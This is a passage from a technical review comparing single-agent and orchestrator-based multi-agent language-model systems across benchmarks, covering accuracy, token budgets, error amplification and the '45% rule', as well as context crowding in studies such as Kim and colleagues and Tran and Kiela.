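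Planning in advance uses far fewer model calls and tokens. In the three models for which Liu and colleagues compared usage, step-by-step work took 23.2 times as many model calls per procedure and generated 3.64 times as many tokens per run. Part of the difference in calls comes from reusing the same workflow for about five versions of each procedure with different data.

Much of the accuracy gap seems to come from workflows that are broken from the start. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% of runs planned in advance produced nothing that could be scored, compared with 0.2% of step-by-step runs. Showing six models the input data before they wrote the workflow barely changed accuracy (−0.2 points on average). Letting models run the workflow, read the results and rewrite it raised accuracy for all eight models tested, by an average of 6.2 points. In the three models examined more closely, 93% of this gain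 came from repairing invalid workflows.

Most of the repaired workflows had wrong tool arguments or wrong references to the output of earlier steps. A program can detect such errors without running anything, as StateMirror does for single commands. Error messages from such a check, without any results from a run, recovered about three-quarters of the gain. A simple validity check therefore greatly helps a planner that never sees the environment, but problems like the missing tomato still require a branch or a new plan.

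### Different models in the two roles

A separate planner and executor can use different models. Zambrano and colleagues tried all nine planner-executor combinations of their three models, and the best was GPT-4.1 mini as planner with Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor. Using a list of subgoals, this pair solved 10.7% of the tasks at least once, compared with 5.7% when Gemini filled both roles and 5.1% when GPT-4.1 mini did. But another mixed pair, with Gemini as planner and Qwen as executor, solved only 3.2%.

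The choice of executor mattered more than the choice of planner. Averaged over all planners and plan formats, the share of tasks solved at least once was 7.9% with Gemini as executor, 5.1% with GPT-4.1 mini and 4.5% with Qwen. The corresponding averages for the three planners were between 5.5% and 6.5%.

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion. Their orchestrator runs on Qwen3-8B and directs three sub-agents that search the web, run code and read files. They compared it with single agents that use the tools directly, including one on the larger Qwen3-32B. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with reasoning switched on for the orchestrator and the single agents.

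| Benchmark | Questions | Single agent, 8B | Orchestrator and sub-agents, 8B | Single agent, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 165 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| MuSiQue (linked look-ups) | 200 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 200 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |

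The small divided system matched the larger single agent on GAIA, beat it on AIME and scored slightly lower on the other three benchmarks. It was also about four times as fast, taking 8.5 seconds per question compared with 34.3.

But the sub-agents can't have caused the gain on AIME, because with reasoning on, the orchestrator made no tool calls on those problems. It made only five across the 198 GPQA questions. On each of the other three benchmarks, the divided system beat a single agent of the same size by two questions. Without reasoning, the results at equal size were mixed, and the divided system scored lower on GAIA, at 12.7% compared with 15.2%.

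Another difference between the two designs is that the orchestrator reads a compact record of its analysis and past steps, while the single agent rereads its entire history. Removing this record lowered the orchestrator's score from 55.0% to 36.7% on AIME and from 58.6% to 50.5% on GPQA, but raised it from 14.0% to 18.0% on MuSiQue. The record may therefore explain much of the advantage on AIME and GPQA that appears, in the headline comparison, to come from collaboration.

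Żywot and colleagues then varied the size of the sub-agents' model on GAIA. With a reasoning 8B orchestrator, the system scored 23.0% with 1.7B sub-agents, 23.0% with 8B and 23.6% with 32B. Without reasoning, it scored 7.9% with 1.7B sub-agents and 12.7% with 8B. They conclude that the planner limits such systems more than the executors do, which agrees with Cai and colleagues' finding for Wikipedia searches.

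The disagreement with the web-agent results probably arises because "planner" covers different roles in the two systems. In Zambrano and colleagues' experiment, the planner sees one screenshot and takes no further part in the task, so the executor has to interpret every new page and choose every action. In Żywot and colleagues' system, the orchestrator reads each result and decides what to do next, while a sub-agent handles one short request at a time. In both, the stronger model helped most in the role that had to respond to new information.

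## Five architectures compared on six benchmarks

Most comparisons of planners and executors cover only one or two kinds of task, so it is hard to tell how much a result depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests five designs on six benchmarks covering financial research, web research, office work, a crafting game, bug fixing and command-line work.

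The study's 2025 preprint covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, where a configuration is one model in one design on one benchmark. The current version adds two coding benchmarks and covers 260 configurations. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

Some of the claims became weaker between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint's statistical model explained 51% of the variation in success on configurations not used to fit it. In the journal version, the figure is 37%, or 41% with a different measure of model ability. The journal abstract also omits the error amplification figures from the preprint's abstract, which were 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for an orchestrator.

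### The designs and their budgets

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Single agent: one agent works alone for up to 10 iterations.
- Independent: three agents work in parallel without exchanging messages, and a final step combines their outputs.
- Centralized: an orchestrator directs three sub-agents for up to five rounds. The sub-agents communicate only with the orchestrator.
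- Decentralized: three agents debate for three rounds without an orchestrator and settle on an answer by consensus.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the sub-agents, which can also send each other a limited number of messages.

The centralized design is the orchestrator design from the earlier cases. In the independent design, several agents work without communicating, so comparing it with the others helps separate the benefit of communication from the benefit of extra attempts.

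All five designs had the same tools and task prompts. The first four benchmarks used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The count of 260 configurations is based on eight models for the coding benchmarks, although the published results list nine.

Kim and colleagues report that they matched the designs at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while an orchestrator and its sub-agents took 27.7. With equal budgets, the single agent could spend about 670 tokens on each turn and the orchestrator system only about 170. Larger teams would have even less. Across the designs, the number of turns T grew with the number of agents n roughly as

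T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

which predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten.

The budgets were only loosely matched. The single agent had at most 10 iterations, whereas three sub-agents with three iterations in each of five rounds had up to 45. The orchestrator design had about a third as many successes per token as the single agent, at almost the same success rate. This implies that it used about three times as many tokens in total, even if reasoning tokens were equal. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for auditing such comparisons, classes the budgets as approximately matched. Extra tokens should help a team, so they can't explain why an orchestrator did worse on some tasks, but they may explain part of its gains on others.

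### Financial research and a crafting game

The table shows average success across models. The relative change is the change in points divided by the single agent's success rate. For the two coding benchmarks, the last column is calculated from the published results for each model.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Change with orchestrator, points | Relative change | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
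| Finance-Agent (financial research) | 50 | 34.9% | +28.2 | +80.8% | Decentralized, +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 100 | 31.8% | +0.1 | +0.2% | Decentralized, +9.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 100 | 62.9% | −0.8 | −1.2% | Decentralized, +5.7% |
| PlanCraft (crafting game) | 100 | 56.8% | −28.6 | −50.3% | Hybrid, −39.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 20 | 52.2% | −1.7 | −3.1% | Hybrid, −2.1% |
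| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 20 | 34.4% | −6.7 | −19.2% | Independent, +1.6% |

The gain on Finance-Agent and the loss on PlanCraft are almost the same size in points. The gain looks larger in relative terms because the single agent started from a lower score on Finance-Agent.

A question in Finance-Agent typically takes an expert 15 to 30 minutes. One sub-agent can study a company's revenue, another its costs and a third its competitors, and each can start without the others' results. The orchestrator then combines their three reports. But independent agents, which exchange no messages, also did 57% better than a single agent on these questions. Most of the gain seems to come from having several agents work on a question, not from an orchestrator's supervision.

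PlanCraft tasks are hard to divide because every action changes what the next one can use. The agent has to make a Minecraft item from the materials in its inventory. Suppose it has two logs and needs a wooden pickaxe. It turns the logs into eight planks, two of the planks into four sticks, and then three planks and two sticks into the pickaxe. A single agent sees the new inventory after each action. If an orchestrator gives the sticks to one sub-agent and the pickaxe to another, the second has to wait for the first, so the split saves no time. The second sub-agent also has to find out what is left. If it acts on an old inventory, it may attempt an invalid action, using planks that are already gone.

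Kim and colleagues also attribute the loss to the token budget, because tracking the inventory uses most of an agent's tokens and messages to other agents then leave too few for reasoning. If that is right, a larger budget might reduce the loss.

The researchers also used traces to estimate how much useful information the agents exchanged. They sampled ten lines of reasoning before and after coordination and measured how far uncertainty about success fell. On Finance-Agent, it fell by an average of 1.4 bits in successful runs and 0.4 bits in failed ones. The drop also correlated strongly with a team's advantage over the single agent (r = 0.71). On PlanCraft, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (r = 0.18), which suggests that the messages there contained little useful information.

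A score for task complexity does not capture this difference. Kim and colleagues rated each benchmark from 0 to 1 and concluded that teams help below about 0.40 and do harm above it. Finance-Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) both fall just above that threshold, but their results were opposite. The score is also partly circular, because one of its three components is how much worse teams had done on the benchmark. A better guide is whether parts of a task can proceed without each other's results, though this is harder to quantify.

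On BrowseComp-Plus, an orchestrator made almost no difference and independent agents did 35% worse than a single agent, even though web research also seems easy to divide. The independent agents may have done worse because only one of the three found the right page, and the step that combined their answers had no way to identify which one. The debating agents did best, perhaps because they could compare their evidence before answering.

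Kim and colleagues also used BrowseComp-Plus to test systems whose orchestrator and sub-agents ran on different models. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents did better than the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 directing Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 42% when they swapped roles. For the GPT-5 pair the figures were 19% and 21%, and for the Gemini pair 18% and 23%. This is the opposite of what Cai and colleagues and Żywot and colleagues found, but differences of two to five questions in 100 could easily be due to chance. The evidence that mixing models lowers accuracy is clearer, since the seven mixed orchestrator systems scored an average of 12.6 points below systems that used the stronger model in every role.

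### What the error amplification factors measure

In the Google Research blog post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) wrote that independent agents "amplified errors by 17.2x" and that an orchestrator limited the amplification to 4.4x. They described amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and presented the difference as a safety benefit of the orchestrator design.

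Independent agents could not have failed 17 times as often as the single agent in this experiment. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a system that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often.

The actual ratio follows from the average success rates on the first four benchmarks, which were 0.466 for a single agent, 0.370 for independent agents and 0.463 for an orchestrator. Dividing the failure rates gives

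independent: (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18
orchestrator: (1 − 0.463) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.537 / 0.534 = 1.01.

Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, while the orchestrator design failed about as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for task-level error amplification. The orchestrator's average of 1.01 is slightly below that range, but its results varied widely between benchmarks. Compared with a single agent, it failed 43% less often on Finance-Agent and 66% more often on PlanCraft.

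The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are estimated from the tokens in traces. An error can take up more of a trace without causing another task to fail, for example if three agents repeat it but the final answer leaves it out. The confusion between trace-level errors and task failures began with the preprint, which defined error amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities but reported 17.2. The current version separates the trace-level figure from the task-level one.

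A third measure, the rate of factual errors, also shows much smaller effects than the figures of 17.2 and 4.4. Kim and colleagues found that this rate was 4.6% higher with independent agents than with a single agent. In the three designs whose agents communicate, it was 22.7% lower on average. This supports the idea that an orchestrator or a debate catches some mistakes.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes the factors in a misleading context, alongside a theorem about the ratio of a team's failure probability to a single agent's. According to the theorem, this ratio is at most n for a team of n independent agents. Kim and colleagues used three agents, so a factor of 17.2 would violate the theorem if it measured this ratio.

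The amplification factors also did not significantly predict success on their own. In the preprint, high amplification seemed to do more harm when agents had more tools (p = 0.007), but with all 260 configurations the estimated effect reversed sign and was no longer significant (p = 0.33). An interaction between amplification and the single agent's success rate remained significant in a test that allows for the small number of benchmarks (p = 0.030), but not after correction for testing many predictors at once.

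Kim and colleagues assigned each design one amplification value and used it as a predictor on every benchmark, so the analysis has only five amplification values. The designs also differ in the number of messages, turns and repeated pieces of work, and five values are not enough to separate the effect of amplification from the effects of these differences.

### Which errors an orchestrator reduced

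Kim and colleagues sorted errors in the traces into four categories. The table gives the rates for each category in per cent, with a dash where no figure was published.

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7 | 16.8 | 9.1 | 11.5 | – |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 26.4 |
| Context omission | 15.8–25.2 | 24.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 | – |
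| Coordination failure | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 12.4 |

Numerical drift is the buildup of small rounding or unit-conversion mistakes until a value is more than 5% off. A context omission is a failure to use a fact or state that an agent has already established and that the current step needs. These omissions were about half to two-thirds less common with an orchestrator than with a single agent.

Kim and colleagues attribute the reduction to the step in which the orchestrator combines the reports. It can recover facts there that a single agent has to find in one long history. The orchestrators in the office workflows left necessary information out of their instructions, but an orchestrator that loses some facts when it delegates can still recover others when it combines the reports.

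Coordination failures include misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents working from different versions of the current state. Designs without communication don't have them. The rate is only 1.8% with an orchestrator but 12.4% in the hybrid design, which suggests that direct messages between sub-agents add more confusion than an orchestrator alone.

However, the 1.8% does not include every error that delegation causes. When GPT-5 asked a sub-agent about a song instead of a novel, the sub-agent read the message correctly and no agents conflicted. The instruction itself was wrong, an error that does not clearly fit any of the four categories. The categories also leave out running out of iterations, which is a likely way to fail on a task like PlanCraft. These gaps may help explain why the orchestrator design had lower error rates in three categories but no higher success on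 average.

### The 45% rule

The study's best-known practical advice is that a team is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The reasoning is that a team has less room to improve on an agent that usually succeeds, but still has the overhead of coordination.

The number comes from the statistical model of success. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, set out the calculation. In the current version, the estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to

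0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45% success. Below this level the model predicts a gain from more agents, and above it a loss.

Other work suggests why such a threshold might exist but also why it should vary. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers agents that discuss their answers. If each round corrects a share a of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, discussion lowers accuracy once accuracy exceeds

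p* = a / (a + b).

If a round corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones, the threshold is 60%. Agents that start at 50% accuracy gain five percentage points in the next round, while agents that start at 70% lose five. If the two shares were reversed, the threshold would be 40%. The formula is a simplification because it assumes that the shares stay constant however many agents are right, but it gives no reason to expect a 45% threshold on every task.

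Kim and colleagues checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and coding benchmark, and it correctly predicted whether a team would beat the single agent in 15 of them. But for each combination, they compared the single agent with the best of the four teams. If all five designs were equally good and no scores were tied, the best team would beat the single agent 80% of the time by chance, so a predicted gain was likely to occur even if teams had no real advantage.

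A developer who must choose a design in advance needs a different comparison, so the table uses only the orchestrator design. It includes all 18 published combinations, including those for the ninth model.

| Single-agent success | Combinations | Orchestrator better | Equal | Orchestrator worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 45% or above | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The rule evidently predicts losses much better than gains. With an orchestrator, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% to 35% on SWE-bench Verified, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 50%, both as predicted. But on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 mini started at 30%, well below the threshold, and still fell to 15%.

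The single agent averaged below 45% on three benchmarks, where an orchestrator changed success by +80.8%, +0.2% and −19.2%. On the three benchmarks where the single agent averaged higher, an orchestrator reduced success by between 1.2% and 50.3%. A low single-agent score leaves room for improvement but does not show that the task can be divided.

### The rule under statistical checks

Kim and colleagues call the fading gains "capability saturation" and describe it as their most robust finding.

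| Term in the model | p-value allowing for six benchmarks | p-value corrected for 19 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent success | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Single-agent success × number of agents | 0.105 | 0.084 |

The middle column accounts for the fact that the 260 configurations are not independent, since they share six benchmarks. The last column corrects for the chance that at least one of 19 predictors looks significant by luck. The usual cut-off for both columns is 0.05.

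Single-agent success passes both checks, but its positive coefficient means only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent also does well. This is expected and would be true even if teams always helped. The 45% threshold depends on the second term, which measures whether adding agents helps less as the single agent improves, and that term fails both checks. The rule may still be right, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than the word "robust" suggests. The journal version calls the rule a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

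The full model is also less reliable outside the data it was fitted to. It correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations from the same benchmarks. Kim and colleagues then tested it on BrowseComp-Plus with three new language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three. The hybrid systems scored 39% to 44%, compared with 48% to 50% for the best design. The simpler 45% rule did better. GPT-5.2 scored 45% with a single agent and gained three points from the best team, while the Gemini models started at 36% and 34% and both gained 14 points.

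The coding results add limited evidence because each combination of model and design had only 20 tasks, with a typical margin of error of plus or minus 20 points. More than half of the average loss on Terminal-Bench comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from 45% to 10% with an orchestrator. Chance can also make the rule look better than it is, because a single agent that has an unlucky run both looks weak and is easier for a team to beat.

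Results can vary widely between repeated runs, even in bigger tests. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) found differences from −3 to +18 points when the intended set-up stayed the same. Seven of ten recent team designs had reported gains smaller than this variation.

### A test with customers

All six benchmarks give an agent a task and leave it to work alone. Yang and Shi tested whether the 45% rule also applies when an agent has to talk to a customer. They published their plan before running the experiment, which makes it harder to choose an analysis to suit the results.

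The experiment used τ²-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. In the single-agent design, one agent talked to the customer and used the tools itself. In the divided design, an orchestrator talked to the customer, one sub-agent read and changed the database, and another gave advice on company policy. The systems had about 7,950 conversations in total, using six small and medium-sized models.

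The orchestrator design did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic checks that the system worked, and tied in the other. The main analysis used 12 combinations, in which the orchestrator design scored 28 points lower on average. The 45% rule predicted a gain in two cases, but the orchestrator design scored 13 points lower in one and 22 points lower in the other. Yang and Shi could not determine whether the loss was larger when the single agent performed better, because results varied too much between models and companies.

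Some of the loss probably comes from a fault in this particular orchestrator. Only the database agent could see the descriptions of the database tools, so the orchestrator wrote instructions without knowing the tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders for database changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi had prepared a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. The results also depended on which model played the customer. In the tied case, where the single agent scored close to 45%, changing that model produced a 10-point gain for the orchestrator.

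The result is therefore a good reason to test the rule before applying it to a new setting, but it doesn't show how every orchestrator for customer service would perform. Kim and colleagues likewise did not tune their prompts for individual models, and an orchestrator with better instructions might delegate less on a task like PlanCraft. The main models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. As models improve, more of them will score above 45% on these benchmarks, but developers will also give them harder tasks where they initially score below that level.

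Token budgets may matter as much as prompts. An average of 4,800 reasoning tokens is very little for a team that takes nearly 28 turns, and a larger budget might reduce some of the losses. In Yang and Shi's experiment, the orchestrator design at best matched the single agent once its limit was removed, and it then used 5.5 times as many tokens in a typical conversation.

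## Equal token budgets and crowded contexts

An orchestrator that uses several times as many tokens as a single agent may do better because of the extra tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both designs the same token budget, and single agents generally did as well as or better than teams. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, found the opposite with batches of clinical tasks. In batches of 80 tasks, an orchestrator that gave each task to its own sub-agent got 65.3% right, while a single agent got 16.6%.

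Both results can be right, since the balance between losses at handoffs and losses in long contexts depends on the task.

### Why a message cannot add information

Tran and Kiela used multi-hop questions, which require several facts, each leading to the next. The question about the Earl of Eglinton's paternal grandmother has two hops, from the Earl to his father, then to his father's mother.

Their theoretical argument rests on the Data Processing Inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M a message computed from C. Then

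I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M),

where I(Y;C) is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces the uncertainty about Y. Rewriting C as a message can keep information about the answer or discard it, but cannot create any.

Suppose a book came out in 2015, 2016, 2017 or 2018, with equal probability. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The publisher's page removes both bits, so an agent that reads it is right 100% of the time. If a sub-agent reads the page and reports only that the book came out before 2017, its message carries 1 bit. Two years remain possible, and the orchestrator's best guess is right 50% of the time. If the sub-agent had reported "2016", its message would have carried both bits, so even a very short message can keep everything that matters.

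The same logic applies to error rates. An agent with the full context could write the message itself and then answer from it as the orchestrator would, so if it makes the best possible use of its context, its error rate can't be higher than the orchestrator's.

That condition is the argument's main premise, which Tran and Kiela call perfect context utilization. If the single agent overlooks the date in a long context, it has to guess among four years and is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% for the orchestrator with its 1-bit report. The inequality still holds, because the date is still in the context and the inequality compares what C and M contain, not what a model gets out of them. The orchestrator has this advantage only if the sub-agent reads less at a time, since a sub-agent that summarises the same crowded context may overlook the same date.

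Extra thinking can also improve a model's answer without adding information. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, exchanging messages is one way to do that thinking, so the theorem alone doesn't determine which design performs better with equal tokens. The theorem assumes that the single agent has all the evidence, but sub-agents can add new information if they run searches that the single agent never runs.

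Dividing the evidence among sub-agents can also lose information, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates with three random bits. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, so finding it requires all three bits, and any two give no information about it. If three sub-agents held one bit each and reported only what looked informative, each would leave out its bit, and the orchestrator could not work out the answer.

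### Single agents with the same thinking budget

Tran and Kiela capped thinking tokens, the text a model writes as intermediate reasoning, at six levels from 100 to 10,000. Prompts and final answers did not count toward the cap. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES and on the four-hop questions from MuSiQue. The agents got the question but no documents or search tools, so they had to answer from memory.

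A single agent competed with five kinds of team that shared the budget between their members:

- Sequential: a planner writes ordered steps, one agent does each step, and another agent writes the answer from their outputs.
- Subtask-parallel: a planner splits the question into independent parts, and several agents work on them at once.
- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the whole question.
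- Debate: two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- Ensemble: several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The sequential and subtask-parallel teams most resemble the orchestrator design, but their planner cannot react to results. Their sub-agents also see the user's question, which protects them from mistakes like GPT-5's instruction to look up a song.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models and two datasets.

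| Thinking budget | Single agent | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

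Most teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but neither design can reason usefully with so few. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average at every budget. It beat the subtask-parallel team in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and budget, and the sequential team in 35. The other three teams almost matched it at 10,000 tokens.

The single agent often stopped well short of the token cap, so extra thinking doesn't explain its lead. With 10,000 tokens available on FRAMES, Qwen3 working alone used an average of 1,307 and got 26.3% right. The ensemble used 5,571 and got the same score.

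Tran and Kiela describe the single agent as the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget above 100 tokens. The exceptions in their figures are all with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FRAMES with 500 tokens, that model scored 66.0% as a sequential team and 60.0% as a single agent. On MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% in a debate and 41.9% as a single agent. Prompting the single agent to weigh several interpretations first raised its MuSiQue score to 45.5%, which closed most of the gap with debate.

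Only some of the teams' errors came from losing a correct answer before the final output. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 MuSiQue questions, while the reverse happened on 72. In 23 of the 124, the team had the correct answer in its reasoning but failed to give it, and in the other 101 the answer never appeared in its reasoning. Tran and Kiela found that the team considered more people and places and drifted away from the question. An earlier message may still have dropped a fact the team needed, which their count would not show.

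### Problems with budgets and benchmarks

Equal budgets are hard to enforce on Gemini because Google treats the setting as a guide rather than a limit. With a requested budget of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the Gemini 2.5 Flash single agent used 1,687 thinking tokens by Google's count, but the visible reasoning was only about 359 tokens. The visible text was almost as long at a budget of 1,000. Google's count may include reasoning that it doesn't show, so neither figure reliably measures the work done.

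At the same requested budget, a sequential team makes several calls and produces more visible reasoning than a single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the team wrote about 693 tokens and the single agent 390. Researchers who match only the requested budget may therefore give the team more reasoning and attribute the result to teamwork.

To check the benchmark, Tran and Kiela reworded the MuSiQue questions. Small changes of phrasing lowered the single agent's accuracy slightly, while complete rewrites raised it from 33.1% to 35.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens. They interpret this as evidence that models had memorised the original questions, but memorisation should make rewritten questions harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the new versions, so they may have been clearer to it. The single agent was more accurate than the sequential team with every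 wording.

The single agent's lead over the sequential team nearly disappeared in a test with a newer model and no token cap. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 49.1% of the MuSiQue questions correctly as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team.

Other studies also look less favourable to teams once the single agent gets comparable resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine of them and found that teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than single-agent baselines that sampled several answers or had a matched budget. In a study by Choi and colleagues (2025), five debating agents averaged 71.5%, compared with 67.0% for one answer from one agent. But a simple vote among the debaters' first answers scored 74.7%, so the debate lowered the score.

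### How well models use a crowded context

Tran and Kiela also tested what happens when a single agent can't use its context well. They corrupted the reasoning Qwen3 had written on MuSiQue, then let it answer. When they replaced 70% of that text with random tokens, the single agent's score fell from 26.0% to 20.0%, while the sequential team's fell only from 22.9% to 22.5%. They left the messages between the team's agents intact, which may be why the team lost so little.

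This tests damaged reasoning rather than a crowded context. Inserting irrelevant sentences comes closer to crowding, and the single agent kept its lead, 25.6% to 23.3%, even with 30 such sentences. But the context was still short, with a thinking budget of 1,000 tokens.

Models' imperfect use of context is easier to see with longer inputs. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Most got steadily worse as inputs grew to 128,000 tokens, and some dropped sharply beyond that. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the accuracy of Jev, a model that chooses from a limited set of outputs, fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. Jev and two ordinary language models used evidence least when it was in the middle of the context.

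However, length alone may do little harm. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) lengthened prompts for abstract puzzles by adding other puzzles without their solutions. When the prompt grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The content of the context seems to matter more than its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five small open models on looking up values in texts of different lengths. Four of them kept at least 97% accuracy with 4,000 tokens of neutral filler. A single statement giving a competing value for the same item multiplied the loss of accuracy by 9 to 110.

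Anchan and Sen found a similar contrast with gpt-oss-20b. When they put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before arithmetic problems, the share of wrong results rose only from 5.5% to 6.0%. But the model increasingly failed to end with a line in a set format, as the start of the prompt instructed. It left out the line in none of its responses without padding and in 25.5% at the greatest length. On their ledger task, where each step can depend on earlier ones, the failure rate per step rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. The model's own earlier errors in its context probably contributed to that rise.

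### Eighty clinical tasks in one context

Klang and colleagues used three kinds of task: finding abstracts in a collection of cancer research, extracting fields from hospital discharge notes, and calculating drug doses. They mixed these in batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, with ten batches for each combination of model and design. An answer had to match the reference exactly, apart from capital letters and spacing.

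The single agent got the whole batch, along with a search tool, a calculator and a tool for fetching notes. In the other design, an orchestrator chose the tool for each task, sent the task to a sub-agent that had only that tool, and then merged the replies. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B, all much weaker than today's best.

| Measure | Design | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
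|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, four models | Orchestrator | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy, four models | Single agent | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| Total tokens, GPT-4.1-mini | Orchestrator | 3,700 | 60,000 |
| Total tokens, GPT-4.1-mini | Single agent | 25,000 | 3.9 million |

The pooled accuracy figures are hard to interpret because many of the large single-agent batches with Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B failed early and returned no usable output. Llama 2 has a context window of 4,096 tokens, so its larger batches may not have fit.

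GPT-4.1-mini gives a cleaner comparison. On batches of five tasks, it scored 96% in both designs. As the batches grew, its accuracy stayed above 91% with the orchestrator but fell to 33.9% with a single agent. Formatting may explain some of that drop, since the single agent had to return its results as valid JSON at the end of a very long run.

The token totals include all input and output, whereas Tran and Kiela counted only reasoning tokens. A single agent rereads its growing conversation at every turn, so its total rises much faster than the number of tasks. With GPT-4.1-mini, the single agent used 5,000 tokens per task in the smallest batches and about 49,000 in the largest, while the orchestrator design stayed at about 750. The orchestrator took three times as long as the single agent on 5 tasks but only about a third as long on 80.

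### One task at a time

Klang and colleagues attribute the result to context isolation, where each sub-agent sees only the material for its own task. But isolation doesn't require an orchestrator. A simple program could take the same list and open a new conversation with a single agent for each task. The study did not include this comparison, so its results don't separate the effect of isolation from that of orchestration.

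A program that handed out the tasks and merged the replies without a model would probably have done at least as well as the orchestrator. A sub-agent's task gets no harder when the batch grows from 5 to 80, yet the orchestrator design lost 25 points. Those errors may have arisen when the orchestrator handed out the tasks or merged the replies. The agent given each task would have to choose among three tools itself, but GPT-4.1-mini did this without any loss in batches of five.

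Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, tested isolation without an orchestrator. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly in three separate attempts, then put several of them in one prompt. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points on graduate-level science questions when it got ten at once. On the full benchmark, including questions the models couldn't reliably answer, eight models scored an average of 10.5 points lower when they got six at once, though Opus 5 lost only 0.9.

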